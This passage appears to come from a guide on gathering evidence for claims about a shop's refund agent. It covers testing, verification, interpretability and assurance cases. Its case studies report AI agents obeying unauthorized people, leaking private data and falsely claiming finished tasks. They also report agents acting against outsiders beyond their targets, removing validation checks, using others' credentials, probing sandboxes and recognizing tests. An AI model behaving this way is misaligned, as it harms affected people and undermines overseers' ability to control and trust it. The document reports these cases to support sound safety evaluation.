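| 10 in 1,000 | 1.3% | 0.2% to 2.4% | Undecided |
| 21 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 0% to 1.5% | Undecided |

Someone who knew only about the 23 changes would have called the claim refuted in all three cases. In the last case, testing about 2,700 pairs with the same rates would bring the top of the interval below 1%, which would support the claim.

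These intervals are wide because they assume the least favorable overlap between the requests that changed on rewording and those that changed on rerunning. The shop can usually get narrower ones with a bootstrap, as Yang, Levy and colleagues do in *Compared to What?* (2026). The shop draws 1,000 pairs at random from its results, with replacement, recalculates the excess, and repeats this 1,000 times to see how much the excess varies.

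*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports one clear and one unclear result from testing a language model that judges other models' answers. One change to the judge's instructions reversed its verdicts 3.3 percentage points more often than rerunning did, with an interval from 2.0 to 4.6. Another change reversed them 0.9 points more often, with an interval that included zero.

A low rerun rate alone is no evidence for Claim 3. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), two similar prompts led to different selections of genes from the same data, although each prompt gave highly stable results when repeated. The prompts also differed slightly in emphasis, which may explain part of the difference. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked AI assistants to recommend products and measured the overlap between two lists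 of brands as the share of all the brands named that appeared on both. The overlap was 50% to 61% for identical questions and 29% for reworded ones. Jack, Lehman and colleagues work for a company in this market, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

Averages can also hide changed decisions. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing the accuracy on reworded tasks by the accuracy on the originals. If rewording made 50 correct decisions wrong and 50 wrong ones correct, the agent would get a perfect score, but 100 customers would get a different answer.

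If the shop wants to know whether one particular fact matters, such as the customer's gender, it should use a different baseline and compare changing that fact with making a neutral edit of about the same length. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. Rewording a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

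### Measure how good the search is

A report that testers made 1,000 attempts and never got an unapproved payment may be strong evidence for Claim 1 or nearly worthless. If every attempt was a polite message about an order under $50, the testers would have found nothing even if R1 ignored the approval rule completely. The philosopher Deborah Mayo says in *Severe Testing* (2019) that a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted the claim if it were false.

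With a random sample, the shop can calculate this probability. For an agent at the limit in Claim 2, the probability is 95% with 2,995 runs, so a clean result means the claim has passed a severe test. No formula gives the probability when the testers choose the requests.

The shop can measure the probability instead, by planting faults and counting how many the testers find. Software engineers call this *mutation testing*. Engineers make 40 copies of R1 and put one deliberate fault in each, for example by adding an instruction to treat every amount as dollars. They confirm that each fault can cause a violation, because no search could find one that has no effect. Then they mix in some unaltered copies and give the testers as much time with each copy as they spent on R1. Suppose the results are as follows:

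| Planted fault | Copies | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the currency | 10 | 10 |
| Accepts an approval that belongs to another order | 10 | 9 |
| Splits a large refund into two payments | 10 | 9 |
| Goes wrong only after an earlier conversation has left a note in memory | 10 | 4 |

The testers found 32 of the 40 faults, a detection rate of 80%. With only 40 faults, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 67%. The testers were also worse at finding memory faults than currency faults, so if they find nothing wrong with R1, the managers have good evidence that it handles currencies correctly but little evidence about its memory.

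Suppose the managers thought there was a 30% chance that R1 had a fault like these, in the same mix. After a clean search with an 80% detection rate, the chance is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

If the search could find only one fault in ten, the chance would fall from 30% to just 28%.

The detection rate applies only to real faults that are about as hard to find as the planted ones. Real faults may well be harder to find, since engineers can only plant faults they have thought of. The shop can reduce this problem by bringing back real faults from earlier versions and by asking people who didn't work on R1 to invent new ones. It should also plant some faults that rarely take effect. If a fault causes a violation in 5% of runs on the right request, a tester who finds that request and runs it once will usually see nothing wrong. She would have to run it 59 times for a 95% chance of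 seeing at least one violation.

Rabanser and colleagues also inject faults, but they do so by making the agent's tools time out or return errors. This measures how well the agent copes with tool failures, rather than how well testers find faults planted in the agent itself.

A report of a failed search should state what the search could have found. After testing its 262 reworded prompts, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* concludes that the results are robust to the rewordings it tried, but does not claim that they are robust to arbitrary rewording.

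### Why a search gives no deployment rate

If testers make R1 break the policy in 30 of 200 attempts, the 15% success rate depends on their skill as much as on R1's behavior. A weaker team might succeed only once in 200 attempts with the same agent. Neither figure estimates how often R1 will break the policy in deployment, because customers do not choose their requests the way testers do.

The shop can partly estimate a rate by counting how often a trigger occurs among live requests. About 20 requests a month come from customers with a closed card and a note in R1's memory. If R1 makes an unapproved payment above $200 in 40% of these cases, the shop should expect about eight such payments a month, which is enough to refute Claim 1 but not Claim 2. Eight is a minimum, because R1 may have other triggers that nobody has found, and a customer who discovers this one can use it every day.

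### Check an alleged counterexample

Suppose a tester reports that R1 paid $260 without approval in a copy of the shop's system. Before the managers declare Claim 1 refuted, someone should make four checks:

1. **Is the input inside the domain?** The request has to be one that could arrive through the web form, with an order history and memory that could really occur. If the tester wrote a note into R1's memory by hand, she has to show that some series of requests could have put it there.
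2. **Is it the right version?** The hash has to match R1's, and the filters and permissions have to be the ones the claim describes.
3. **Is the grading correct?** A person should compare the payment record with the approval log, without relying on the program that raised the alarm.
4. **Does it happen again?** The tester should restore the starting state, including the memory, and run the same request many times.

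A real failure may not recur in the fourth check, which repeats the request. If a request causes a violation in 1 run out of 50, 20 repeats will all be clean about two times out of three. A failure that doesn't recur still refutes Claim 1 if the records pass the first three checks. Repeating the request helps to show how often the failure occurs and whether the test equipment caused it.

### Two cases from 2026

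In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on a server. For two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. The study documents 11 cases, including some in which agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information, or reported that they had finished a task when they had not.

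One such case is enough to refute a claim of the form "this agent never discloses its owner's private information to a stranger". The study cannot be used to test claims about failure rates, because Shapira and colleagues did not set out to estimate them and did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate the share of attempts that succeeded. The cases also do not refute claims about agents with fewer permissions, because these agents had unrestricted access to the command line. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions, so anyone with a claim about a fixed version would have to check the second item on the list carefully.

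The study also describes five cases in which the agents resisted attacks, but these are weak evidence that the agents always would. Several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded. If they had given up sooner, this attack would have counted as another that the agents resisted.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) came across counterexamples during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It discovered the problem through a security alert about unusual data traffic.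 A grader that recorded only whether each agent solved the challenge would have missed it.

These runs refute the claim that the models, in this setup, never act against outsiders unless told to. The same claim about the products the public can buy could still be true, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and deliberately allowed internet access. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's limits. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

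Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that is a poor estimate of the rate even for this one test. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and most of them came from a single line of activity. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

It is less clear whether the agents broke an explicit rule. The Business Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents engage in unauthorised acts in cybersecurity tests* reports OpenAI's statement that its model's two actions used the internet in ways the prompt forbade. But Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Mythos 5 and OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol deceived cybersecurity tests* quotes Anthropic as saying that the prompts set no specific restrictions on internet use. OpenAI also said that the agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks, though nobody had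 told them explicitly how they could use the internet. The claim "the agent stays within its assigned targets" therefore fails on either company's account. Judging the claim "the agent obeys explicit limits on internet use" would require the exact wording of the prompts.

### Why fixing one case does not restore the claim

After the $260 payment, an engineer could add an instruction to ask for approval whenever the customer's card is closed. R1 would probably then handle that request correctly. But if the cause is that R1 treats a note about an old exception as a new approval, requests from customers with open cards can trigger the same fault. One of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed it when someone asked for the whole email that contained it, so a rule against direct requests would not have prevented the disclosure.

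The engineer should therefore vary the failing request one feature at a time until she knows what causes the failure, then test the repair on new requests with the same cause. The repaired agent is a new version that needs its own evidence, and Claim 1 remains false of R1. The team also needs to find out why its earlier tests missed the fault. If the reason is that none included a customer with a history, those tests will also have missed any other faults that depend on a customer's history.

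Comparing the faults found by two independent teams gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose one team finds 12 distinct faults in R1 and the other finds 10, including 4 of the first team's 12. The second team therefore found a third of the first team's faults. If it found the same share of all faults, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 18 between them, so repairing those would leave about 12. The real number is probably higher, because faults that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

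AISI is guarding against more than the particular tricks its agents used. It is restricting internet access in its hacking tests and adding monitors that can block forbidden actions during a test. It also advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its limits, and to restrict in advance what it could do if it tried.

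## Use evidence that covers inputs nobody tested: proofs, enforced limits and internal mechanisms

A restriction on internet access, like the one AISI is introducing, also works against tricks that no tester has thought of. The shop can similarly restrict R1's payments and then prove that no request leads to an unapproved payment. If no restriction can enforce a claim, the shop may need evidence from inside the model.

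### Claim 1 with only an instruction

Suppose R1's instructions include the sentence "Never refund more than $200 without staff approval", and the payment service carries out every command R1 sends. A proof of Claim 1 would have to assume that R1 obeys this sentence on every input. That assumption restates Claim 1, so the proof would be circular. Testing doesn't establish the assumption either, since even 10,000 clean runs don't rule out about 30 unapproved payments a month.

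Models also apply instructions in ways nobody intended. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had taken the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. Replit's agent deleted the live database despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The shop should still keep the sentence, because it probably makes violations rarer.

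### Claim 1 with a limit in the payment service

Now let the payment service check every command itself. When R1 sends a command to pay an amount a on an order, the service applies this rule:

pay if a ≤ 200, or if the approval system holds an approval for that order; otherwise reject

The shop can then prove the managers' first version of Claim 1, that R1 never pays a refund above $200 without recorded approval, by going through the cases:

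1. If a is at most 200, the refund is not above $200, so the claim allows it.
2. If a is above 200 and an approval is on record, the claim allows it too.
3. If a is above 200 and no approval is on record, the service pays nothing.

No other case is possible. The argument does not depend on the customer's message, R1's memory or the model's reasoning, so it also holds for messages nobody has written yet.

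The proof depends on its specification, the exact statement to prove. This specification still allows two $150 refunds on one order. The managers reworded Claim 1 to close that loophole by limiting the total paid on one order, so the reworded claim is false of this service even though the proof is valid.

To fix this, the service can keep a running total T of what it has paid on each order, and use a new rule:

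pay if a > 0 and either T + a ≤ 200 or an approval is on record; otherwise reject

T starts at 0. Suppose an order has no approval and T is at most 200 when a command arrives. If the service rejects the command, T doesn't change. If it pays, the new total is T + a, which the rule limits to 200. The same argument applies to each later command, so T stays at or below 200 after any number of them. The condition a > 0 is necessary because a command to pay −$500 would otherwise lower T from 0 to −500 and make room for a payment of $700.

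A customer with five orders could still collect $200 on each without approval. If the managers want to prevent that, they need another specification, and they can't use a proof to check whether their specifications cover everything they want.

### The premises behind the proof

The proof also depends on a model of the environment, meaning its assumptions about the systems around the payment service. One assumption is that the service finishes each command on an order before starting the next. If two commands for $150 arrive together, and the service reads T = 0 for both before recording either payment, it will pay both. Another assumption is that amounts are in dollars, so a command to pay "180" for a refund of £180 would pass the check. The proof also assumes that R1 has no other way to move money and cannot create or alter approvals.

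The assumption about other routes deserves particular attention. OpenAI's auditing agents, searching for misbehavior in its models, found some that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that were blocking their progress, and tried to get past their sandbox's boundaries. If R1 can find a staff member's password or edit the payment service's code, the shop can no longer conclude anything about R1 from the proof.

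Finally, the program in the proof has to match the program that runs. Someone may have proved the rule for last month's code, or overlooked a maintenance setting that turns the check off. The proof also doesn't show that the service ever answers. A service that froze on every command would satisfy Claim 1. Computer scientists call a program *partially correct* if every answer it gives is right, and *totally correct* if it also always gives an answer.

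An engineer can try to refute each of these premises. Using R1's account in a copy of the system, she can send a $900 command without an approval, send two $150 commands at the same instant, send an amount in pounds and try to write an approval record. She can also compare the hash of the running code with that of the code in the proof. The managers will probably learn more about Claim 1 from a few dozen such attempts than from thousands of ordinary refund requests.

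### What the limit does not change

Suppose R1 orders a large payment without approval on 1 request in 2,000, which led the shop to make 50 unapproved payments a month before the limit was added. The service now rejects 50 commands a month, but R1's choices are no easier to predict. The guarantee covers only the software around the model, and it holds whatever commands the model sends.

Claim 1 therefore still holds, but a single rejection would disprove a claim that R1 never *attempts* an unapproved payment. After a rejection, R1 may pass the case to staff, or it may tell the customer that the money is on its way, which breaks the written policy and counts against Claim 2. The rejection message is a new kind of input, so the shop should include rejected payments in its tests.

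Several research systems enforce limits on agents in a similar way. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, AgentSpec, prevented unsafe actions in over 90% of cases with coding agents. Another, Agent-C, translates rules about the order of actions into logic and uses an automatic solver to enforce them. It achieved perfect compliance on retail and airline tasks. These results cover only rules that someone had written in a form software can check.

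### Proofs about neural networks

The payment service is a few lines of ordinary code. A proof about the model's own choices would have to cover a neural network, and researchers are working on such proofs for smaller networks.

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries either to prove the property for every input in the set or to find a counterexample. For example, a tiny network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output y that adds them. We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so adding the upper limits shows only that y is at most 2. The verifier therefore splits the infinitely many possible inputs into two cases. If x is positive or zero, the second neuron gives 0, so y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron gives 0, so y is again at most 1.

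Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good verifiers avoid most splits by calculating tighter limits.

An annual competition compares these tools on the same problems. In the 2025 round, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, participants had to choose their tools' settings before they could see the final test sets. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools in both years combined calculated limits with splitting. The 2026 problems included these:

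| Network | Size | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 300 neurons | Ten rules linking five facts about the aircraft to the advice |
| Sentence classifier | 128 hidden neurons | All points in a box around a sentence's rewordings get the same label |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | Changing each color value by up to 1/255 does not change the label |
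| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | Changing anything from one pixel to the whole image does not change the label |

Even for the largest network, a proof of this kind covers only small changes to one picture, so proofs for 1,000 pictures do not cover the next one. The transformers are closest in design to a language model, but their designers made them shallow and narrow because full-sized ones are so hard to verify. Language models are far larger, with billions of parameters. Ladner and colleagues do cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), in which Duong, Le and Nguyen work toward verifying large GPT models.

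The verifier sometimes runs out of time even on small image classifiers. The competition's winning tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and failed to decide 5% of them overall and 14% of those for one network.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the winner solved 3,164 problems and had one result that was either incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one such result, and an early prototype had 955. Organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no simple way to check a proof. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

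A proof may also not hold for the network that runs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their numbers. Different machines may round differently, so an input very close to the boundary of a property can be a counterexample on one machine but not on another.

### Why "follows the refund policy" is hard to specify

All the properties in the competition relate numbers to numbers. Suppose the refund policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery if the item arrived damaged. Software can read the delivery date and count the days. But a formal specification also has to define which messages and photos show damage on arrival, and judging that evidence is a large part of the job the shop gave R1. Engineers could let a second neural network define the set, but they would then prove only that R1 agrees with that network, which might be wrong about whether a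 kettle arrived damaged.

The sentence classifier in the table comes closest to proving Claim 3. The method generates rewordings of a sentence, uses a language model to convert each one into a list of 30 numbers, and draws the smallest box that contains all the lists. A verifier can then prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a customer's rewording may fall outside the box if it was not among those generated.

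Bensalem and colleagues list translating informal policies into checkable rules as an open problem. One system they describe, ShieldAgent, extracts rules from policy documents with a recall of 90.1%, so it misses about one rule in ten. The shop can do better by enforcing the parts of its policy about amounts, dates and approvals in software, and using random sampling to estimate how often R1 goes wrong on the parts that need judgment.

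### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

A component that can't be proved correct may still almost always be correct. In an *assume-guarantee contract*, a component's guarantee applies when its inputs satisfy a stated assumption. Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts in which each guarantee holds with a stated probability. Their agent has three layers of protection, because different facts become available at different times. One layer checks the plan against the user's wishes and the rules before the agent looks at its surroundings. The next checks whether the agent may act in the current situation. The last supervises the actions. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

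If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all of them hold is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

At the shop, the layers might be a program that checks R1's plan against the policy, a check that the order data are up to date, and the payment service. If their guarantees hold with probabilities of 0.9995, 0.9997 and 0.9999, the bound is 0.9991, so at most 9 requests in 10,000 would go wrong. This satisfies Claim 2 if the three guarantees together cover the whole policy. The bound holds even if the layers tend to fail on the same requests.

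Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter formula, which adds to the simple bound the probability that each pair of layers fails together. This formula overstates safety when all three layers can fail at once. Suppose the layers share one language model, which makes all three fail on the same 1% of requests and no others. The system is then safe 99% of the time. The simple bound gives 97%, which is true but cautious. The tighter formula adds 1% for each of the three pairs and gives 100%. Adding only two of the pairs would give the correct 99%.

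The larger difficulty is finding the probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues admit that nobody can derive them by analysis for a language-model agent, so engineers have to estimate them from runs and repeat this whenever the model changes. They also say that the steps within a run depend on one another, so the usual statistical formulas don't apply, and that uncertainty grows as more layers are combined. The shop can avoid the dependence between steps by counting each complete request as one observation. But it would still need 29,956 clean runs to support 0.9999 for the payment service with 95% confidence, ten times as many as it needs to support Claim 2 by testing the whole system. Contracts save work mainly when the shop can prove some of the guarantees and only has to estimate the rest.

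An ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. Bensalem and colleagues want a small violation of the assumption to weaken the guarantee only a little. That requires measuring how far apart two behaviors are, and no one has a good measure for the meaning of text. Counting changed letters doesn't work, for example, because "Your order is now refundable" and "Your order is not refundable" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings.

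### What evidence from inside the model would have to show

When a model processes a request, its neurons produce numbers called activations. A *probe* is a simple formula that reads some property from them. Engineers record activations from runs with the property and runs without it, then find weights w and a constant b such that the score

w · a + b

is high for the first group and low for the second, where a is now the list of activations. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, for example, found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. They built probes to detect it in real time, as Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes.

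Suppose the vendor of R1's model builds a probe that detects when R1 is about to order an unapproved payment, and it catches 95% of these cases in the vendor's data. If all those cases involved more than $500, the probe may have learned only to recognize large amounts. To support a claim about new requests, the probe has to work on kinds of request that the engineers left out when they built it, such as gift-card orders. To conclude that no alarm means no unapproved payment, the shop would have to know that R1 can't order one without raising the probe's score. Passed tests can't establish that either, because it is also a claim about all inputs.

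A *mechanistic explanation* goes further than a probe by describing which parts of the network produce a behavior and how. For example, the explanation might be that the model compares the amount with $200, stores the result in a signal A, and asks for approval whenever A is high. Engineers can try to refute this by changing A directly. They take 200 requests for $900, force A to be low, and run R1 in a copy of the payment system with the limit removed. If the explanation is right, R1 should pay all 200 without asking. Suppose it pays 170, but only 4 when the engineers instead make an equally large change to a random signal. Then A clearly affects whether R1 asks, but something else made it ask in the other 30 cases, so the explanation is incomplete.

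A large change may put the network into a state that no real request would produce, and its behavior there may be poor evidence of how it normally behaves. Engineers can reduce this risk by copying the value of A from a real $50 request into the $900 request.

Testers can use an explanation that survives such tests to choose which untested inputs to try. If A depends on the digits in the message, they can spell out "nine hundred dollars" and see whether A stays low. They can also distinguish between rules that fit all the data so far, such as "refund lost parcels" and "refund orders without a delivery date".

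### How far internal evidence reaches now

Changing a model's internal state can help show whether its good test results depend on recognizing that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%, but the model had learned to recognize tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic altered the model's activations during an audit before release to try to suppress this awareness. If misbehavior rises after such a change but not after a random one, the 0% is poor evidence about deployment. The 0% deserves more trust if misbehavior stays at zero, provided that the change really removed the awareness.

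Newer tools translate activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a description can read well and still be misleading. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings with other methods.

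One reason to think such evidence is indispensable is that watching behavior has limits. OpenAI measures alignment with fixed tests, observation of real use and auditing agents, all of which record what a model does. It says that how well the results carry over to unfamiliar situations is a central research question. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that ordinary software does something because a person programmed it to, which is not true of generative AI. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less informative. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

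The case that the evidence is too immature rests largely on the researchers' own reports. Teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both shifted from trying to explain networks completely to working on more immediate safety problems. The Astral Codex Ten essay *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams produced different maps of the concepts inside the same model, and that these maps generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text in some of its production monitors, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

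A more hopeful result came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire. *I Can See Everything* quotes his estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of neurons, counted separately) have one main function in the language model Qwen3-32B. That would make explanations much easier to find, but it would not be enough to show that an agent never does something. The exception could lie in the other 10%, or in the way that well-understood neurons combine on an unusual request.

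The immaturity argument is currently the stronger one when the question is whether to approve an agent on internal evidence alone. It is much weaker against using the same tools to find faults, because a tester can confirm a suspected fault by running the agent. The shop rents its model and cannot see the activations, but it could ask the vendor to examine the copies of R1 with planted faults, mixed with unaltered ones. In a similar trial that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran on a deliberately misaligned model, auditing agents that could read the descriptions did better than those that could not. The shop's testers found only four of the ten planted memory faults. If the vendor found nine with its tools, without flagging the unaltered copies, the managers would have a good reason to take its report on R1's memory seriously.

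## Judge the whole claim and decide when to withdraw it

When the managers decide about R1, they have a proof about the payment service, 3,100 graded test runs, 1,000 reworded requests, a report on planted faults and a forecast. They can write down how each piece of evidence bears on each claim and what would make that evidence no longer count. They can't average the evidence, because the proof has no error rate, the random runs give no information about attackers, and the forecast has no outcome yet.

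### Assurance cases and defeaters

An *assurance case* is a written argument that connects a claim to the evidence for it. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. For Claim 2, the shop's case might look like this:

- **Claim:** R1 breaks the written policy in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests a month.
- **Argument:** R1 never broke the policy in 3,100 test runs, which would be unlikely at a higher rate. This assumes that the runs were a random sample of requests like next month's, that the grader notices violations, and that the shop tested the version it will use.
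- **Evidence:** the run records, the program that drew the sample, a comparison of tested and live requests, the grader's results on 100 known violations, and R1's hash.

A *defeater* is a recorded reason why the argument might fail. A complaint about a wrongful refusal suggests that the claim is false. A wrong hash casts doubt on the evidence, because the testers may have run last month's version. The easiest defeater to miss is one that breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, the records may accurately show that the grader passed all 3,100 runs, but the grader may have passed them only because it can't recognize a wrongful refusal. The shop should mark each defeater as open, answered with evidence, or accepted as a risk by a named manager.

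Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guidance partly because many developers wanted to put the failure-free hours from their records into a formula and read off a safety rating. They describe a client with about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, far more than the formula requires. Ladkin and Littlewood would still want the safety case to document that the statistical model fits the software, that failure detection is perfect, and that future inputs have the same distribution as past ones.

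They use "the same" to mean identical. Some software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The developer's records of ordinary use contain no such combination. If the client's system occasionally produces one, the software will fail even though the inputs otherwise match the records. No shop can promise that next month's requests will be identical to last month's, so this defeater stays in every case for R1. A manager has to accept it, and someone has to keep comparing live requests with the tested ones.

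Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose a "reliability case" for AI that states the operating conditions, measurements and test evidence, and lists the changes that require new evidence.

AI companies and their reviewers already work with arguments of this kind. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviews them. For a 2025 pilot, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) then reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating AI research. It published an original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. A good defeater should likewise make the claimant repair the argument and the reviewer read it again.

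It helps to keep the parts of an argument separate, because a reader can accept the main claim and still doubt a more specific one. In the next round, for example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

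The plan for a review by Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, is also structured as an assurance case. It divides the question of whether OpenAI's models subvert their developers' intentions into four claims. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends partly on the fourth, because if monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, finding no attempts in the logs is much weaker evidence that there were none.

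### Which evidence counts for which claim

| Claim | Can support it | Can refute it | Adds little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (never) | A proof about an enforced limit, with failed attempts to break its premises. A failed search that found most planted faults is weaker support | One confirmed payment without approval | Thousands of ordinary clean runs |
| 2 (rate) | A random sample with few or no violations and a grader whose error rates are known | Too many violations in a random sample, or a full count | The share of attacks that succeed |
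| 3 (stability) | Reworded pairs with reruns, if the whole interval for the excess is below 1% | The same test, if the whole interval is above 1% | A low rate of change between identical runs |
| 4 (forecast) | A first-month share between 4% and 9% | A share outside that range | A formula that someone fitted after the month ended |

Some results hold despite a grader's errors. A claim that has already failed still fails if the grader missed violations, because the true number is even higher, and false alarms don't weaken a clean record.

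### A verdict on the refund agent

A claim is *supported* if the evidence would probably have been different had the claim been false, and no open defeater breaks the argument. It is *refuted* if someone has observed the falsifying condition and the observation has passed the checks on domain, version and grading. Otherwise it is *undecided*. Suppose R1's frozen configuration includes the payment service that keeps a running total for each order.

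**Claim 1 is supported.** The proof covers every request, and an engineer tried 60 times to break its premises and never managed to move any money. One defeater was a maintenance setting that turned the check off, so the shop removed the setting and repeated the proof and the 60 attempts on the new code. The verdict holds only while the hash of the payment service's code stays the same and R1 gets no other way to move money.

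**Claim 2 depends on the grader.** With a perfect grader, 3,100 clean runs put the 95% upper bound at 0.97 violations per 1,000 requests, which is just low enough to support the claim. If the grader catches only 80% of violations, the bound is

0.97 / 0.8 ≈ 1.21 per 1,000

and the claim is undecided. The runs don't refute it either, since nobody has found a violation. The shop can run 644 more requests to reach the 3,744 clean runs that such a grader requires. It may extend the test in this way because one recorded violation anywhere in the 3,744 would still end it, so a bad agent gets no second chance. It could instead have staff regrade the 3,100 runs, since Claim 2 names two trained staff members as the judges anyway.

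**Claim 3 is refuted.** Rewording changed 23 of 1,000 decisions and rerunning changed 2, so the whole interval for the excess is above 1%.

This result also bears on Claim 2. If the policy allowed only one decision on each request, at least one decision in each of the 23 pairs would be a violation. That is at least 23 violations in 2,000 runs, or 1.15%. At that rate, the 3,100 random runs would contain about 36 violations, and even the weaker grader should have caught about 28 of them, but it caught none.

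The 23 pairs may have an innocent explanation. Claim 3 counts passing a request to staff as not approving it, and the policy may allow R1 either to approve the request or to pass it on. Or the grader may miss one kind of mistake, or staff may reword requests more strangely than customers do. Somebody has to read the pairs to find out. If R1 switched between paying and asking staff in all of them, the support for Claim 2 stands. If R1 paid one customer and refused another with the same facts, the clean record has an open defeater, and more runs with the same grader won't remove it.

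**Claim 4 is undecided**, as any forecast is until its outcome arrives.

Before the tests, the managers should have written down which claims the approval depends on. If it depends on all four, R1 can't go into service yet. If it depends only on Claims 1 and 2, they can release R1 once the 23 pairs are shown to be harmless and the extra 644 runs are clean. They still have to withdraw Claim 3 and tell the head of customer service, who asked for that claim.

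### Audit a random sample after release

The shop should monitor R1 by having staff grade a random sample of its live decisions. Complaints are a poor substitute because a customer who gets less than the policy promises may write in, but one who gets too much probably won't.

Suppose the shop releases R1 and audits 5,000 of the first month's 100,000 requests. Claim 2 allows an average of at most 5 violations in a sample of that size, but staff find 14. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding 14 or more would be about 1 in 1,400. The best estimate is 2.8 violations per 1,000 requests, or 280 a month, with a 95% interval from about 150 to 470 a month. Once staff have ruled out false alarms, this result refutes Claim 2.

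The clean test record was probably not just luck. If an agent commits 2.8 violations per 1,000 requests and the grader catches 80% of them, a set of 3,744 runs would show no violations only about once in 4,400 attempts. More likely, the live requests differ from the tested ones, the grader misses more violations than the shop thought, or something in the live system changes R1's behavior. The shop should find out which before it tests a successor, or the successor may pass for the same reason.

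If 12 of the 14 violations happened on a day when the courier's system was down, the audit still refutes Claim 2 for that month, because the sample was random and the claim is about the month's requests. But the shop can't assume that next month will be as bad.

### Tests that allow repeated looking

The calculation for 14 violations assumes that the shop decided to audit 5,000 requests and then looked at the results once. Managers prefer to look every week. If they run a separate test each month with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an agent exactly at the limit has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Looking every day and acting on the worst result also raises the chance of a false alarm.

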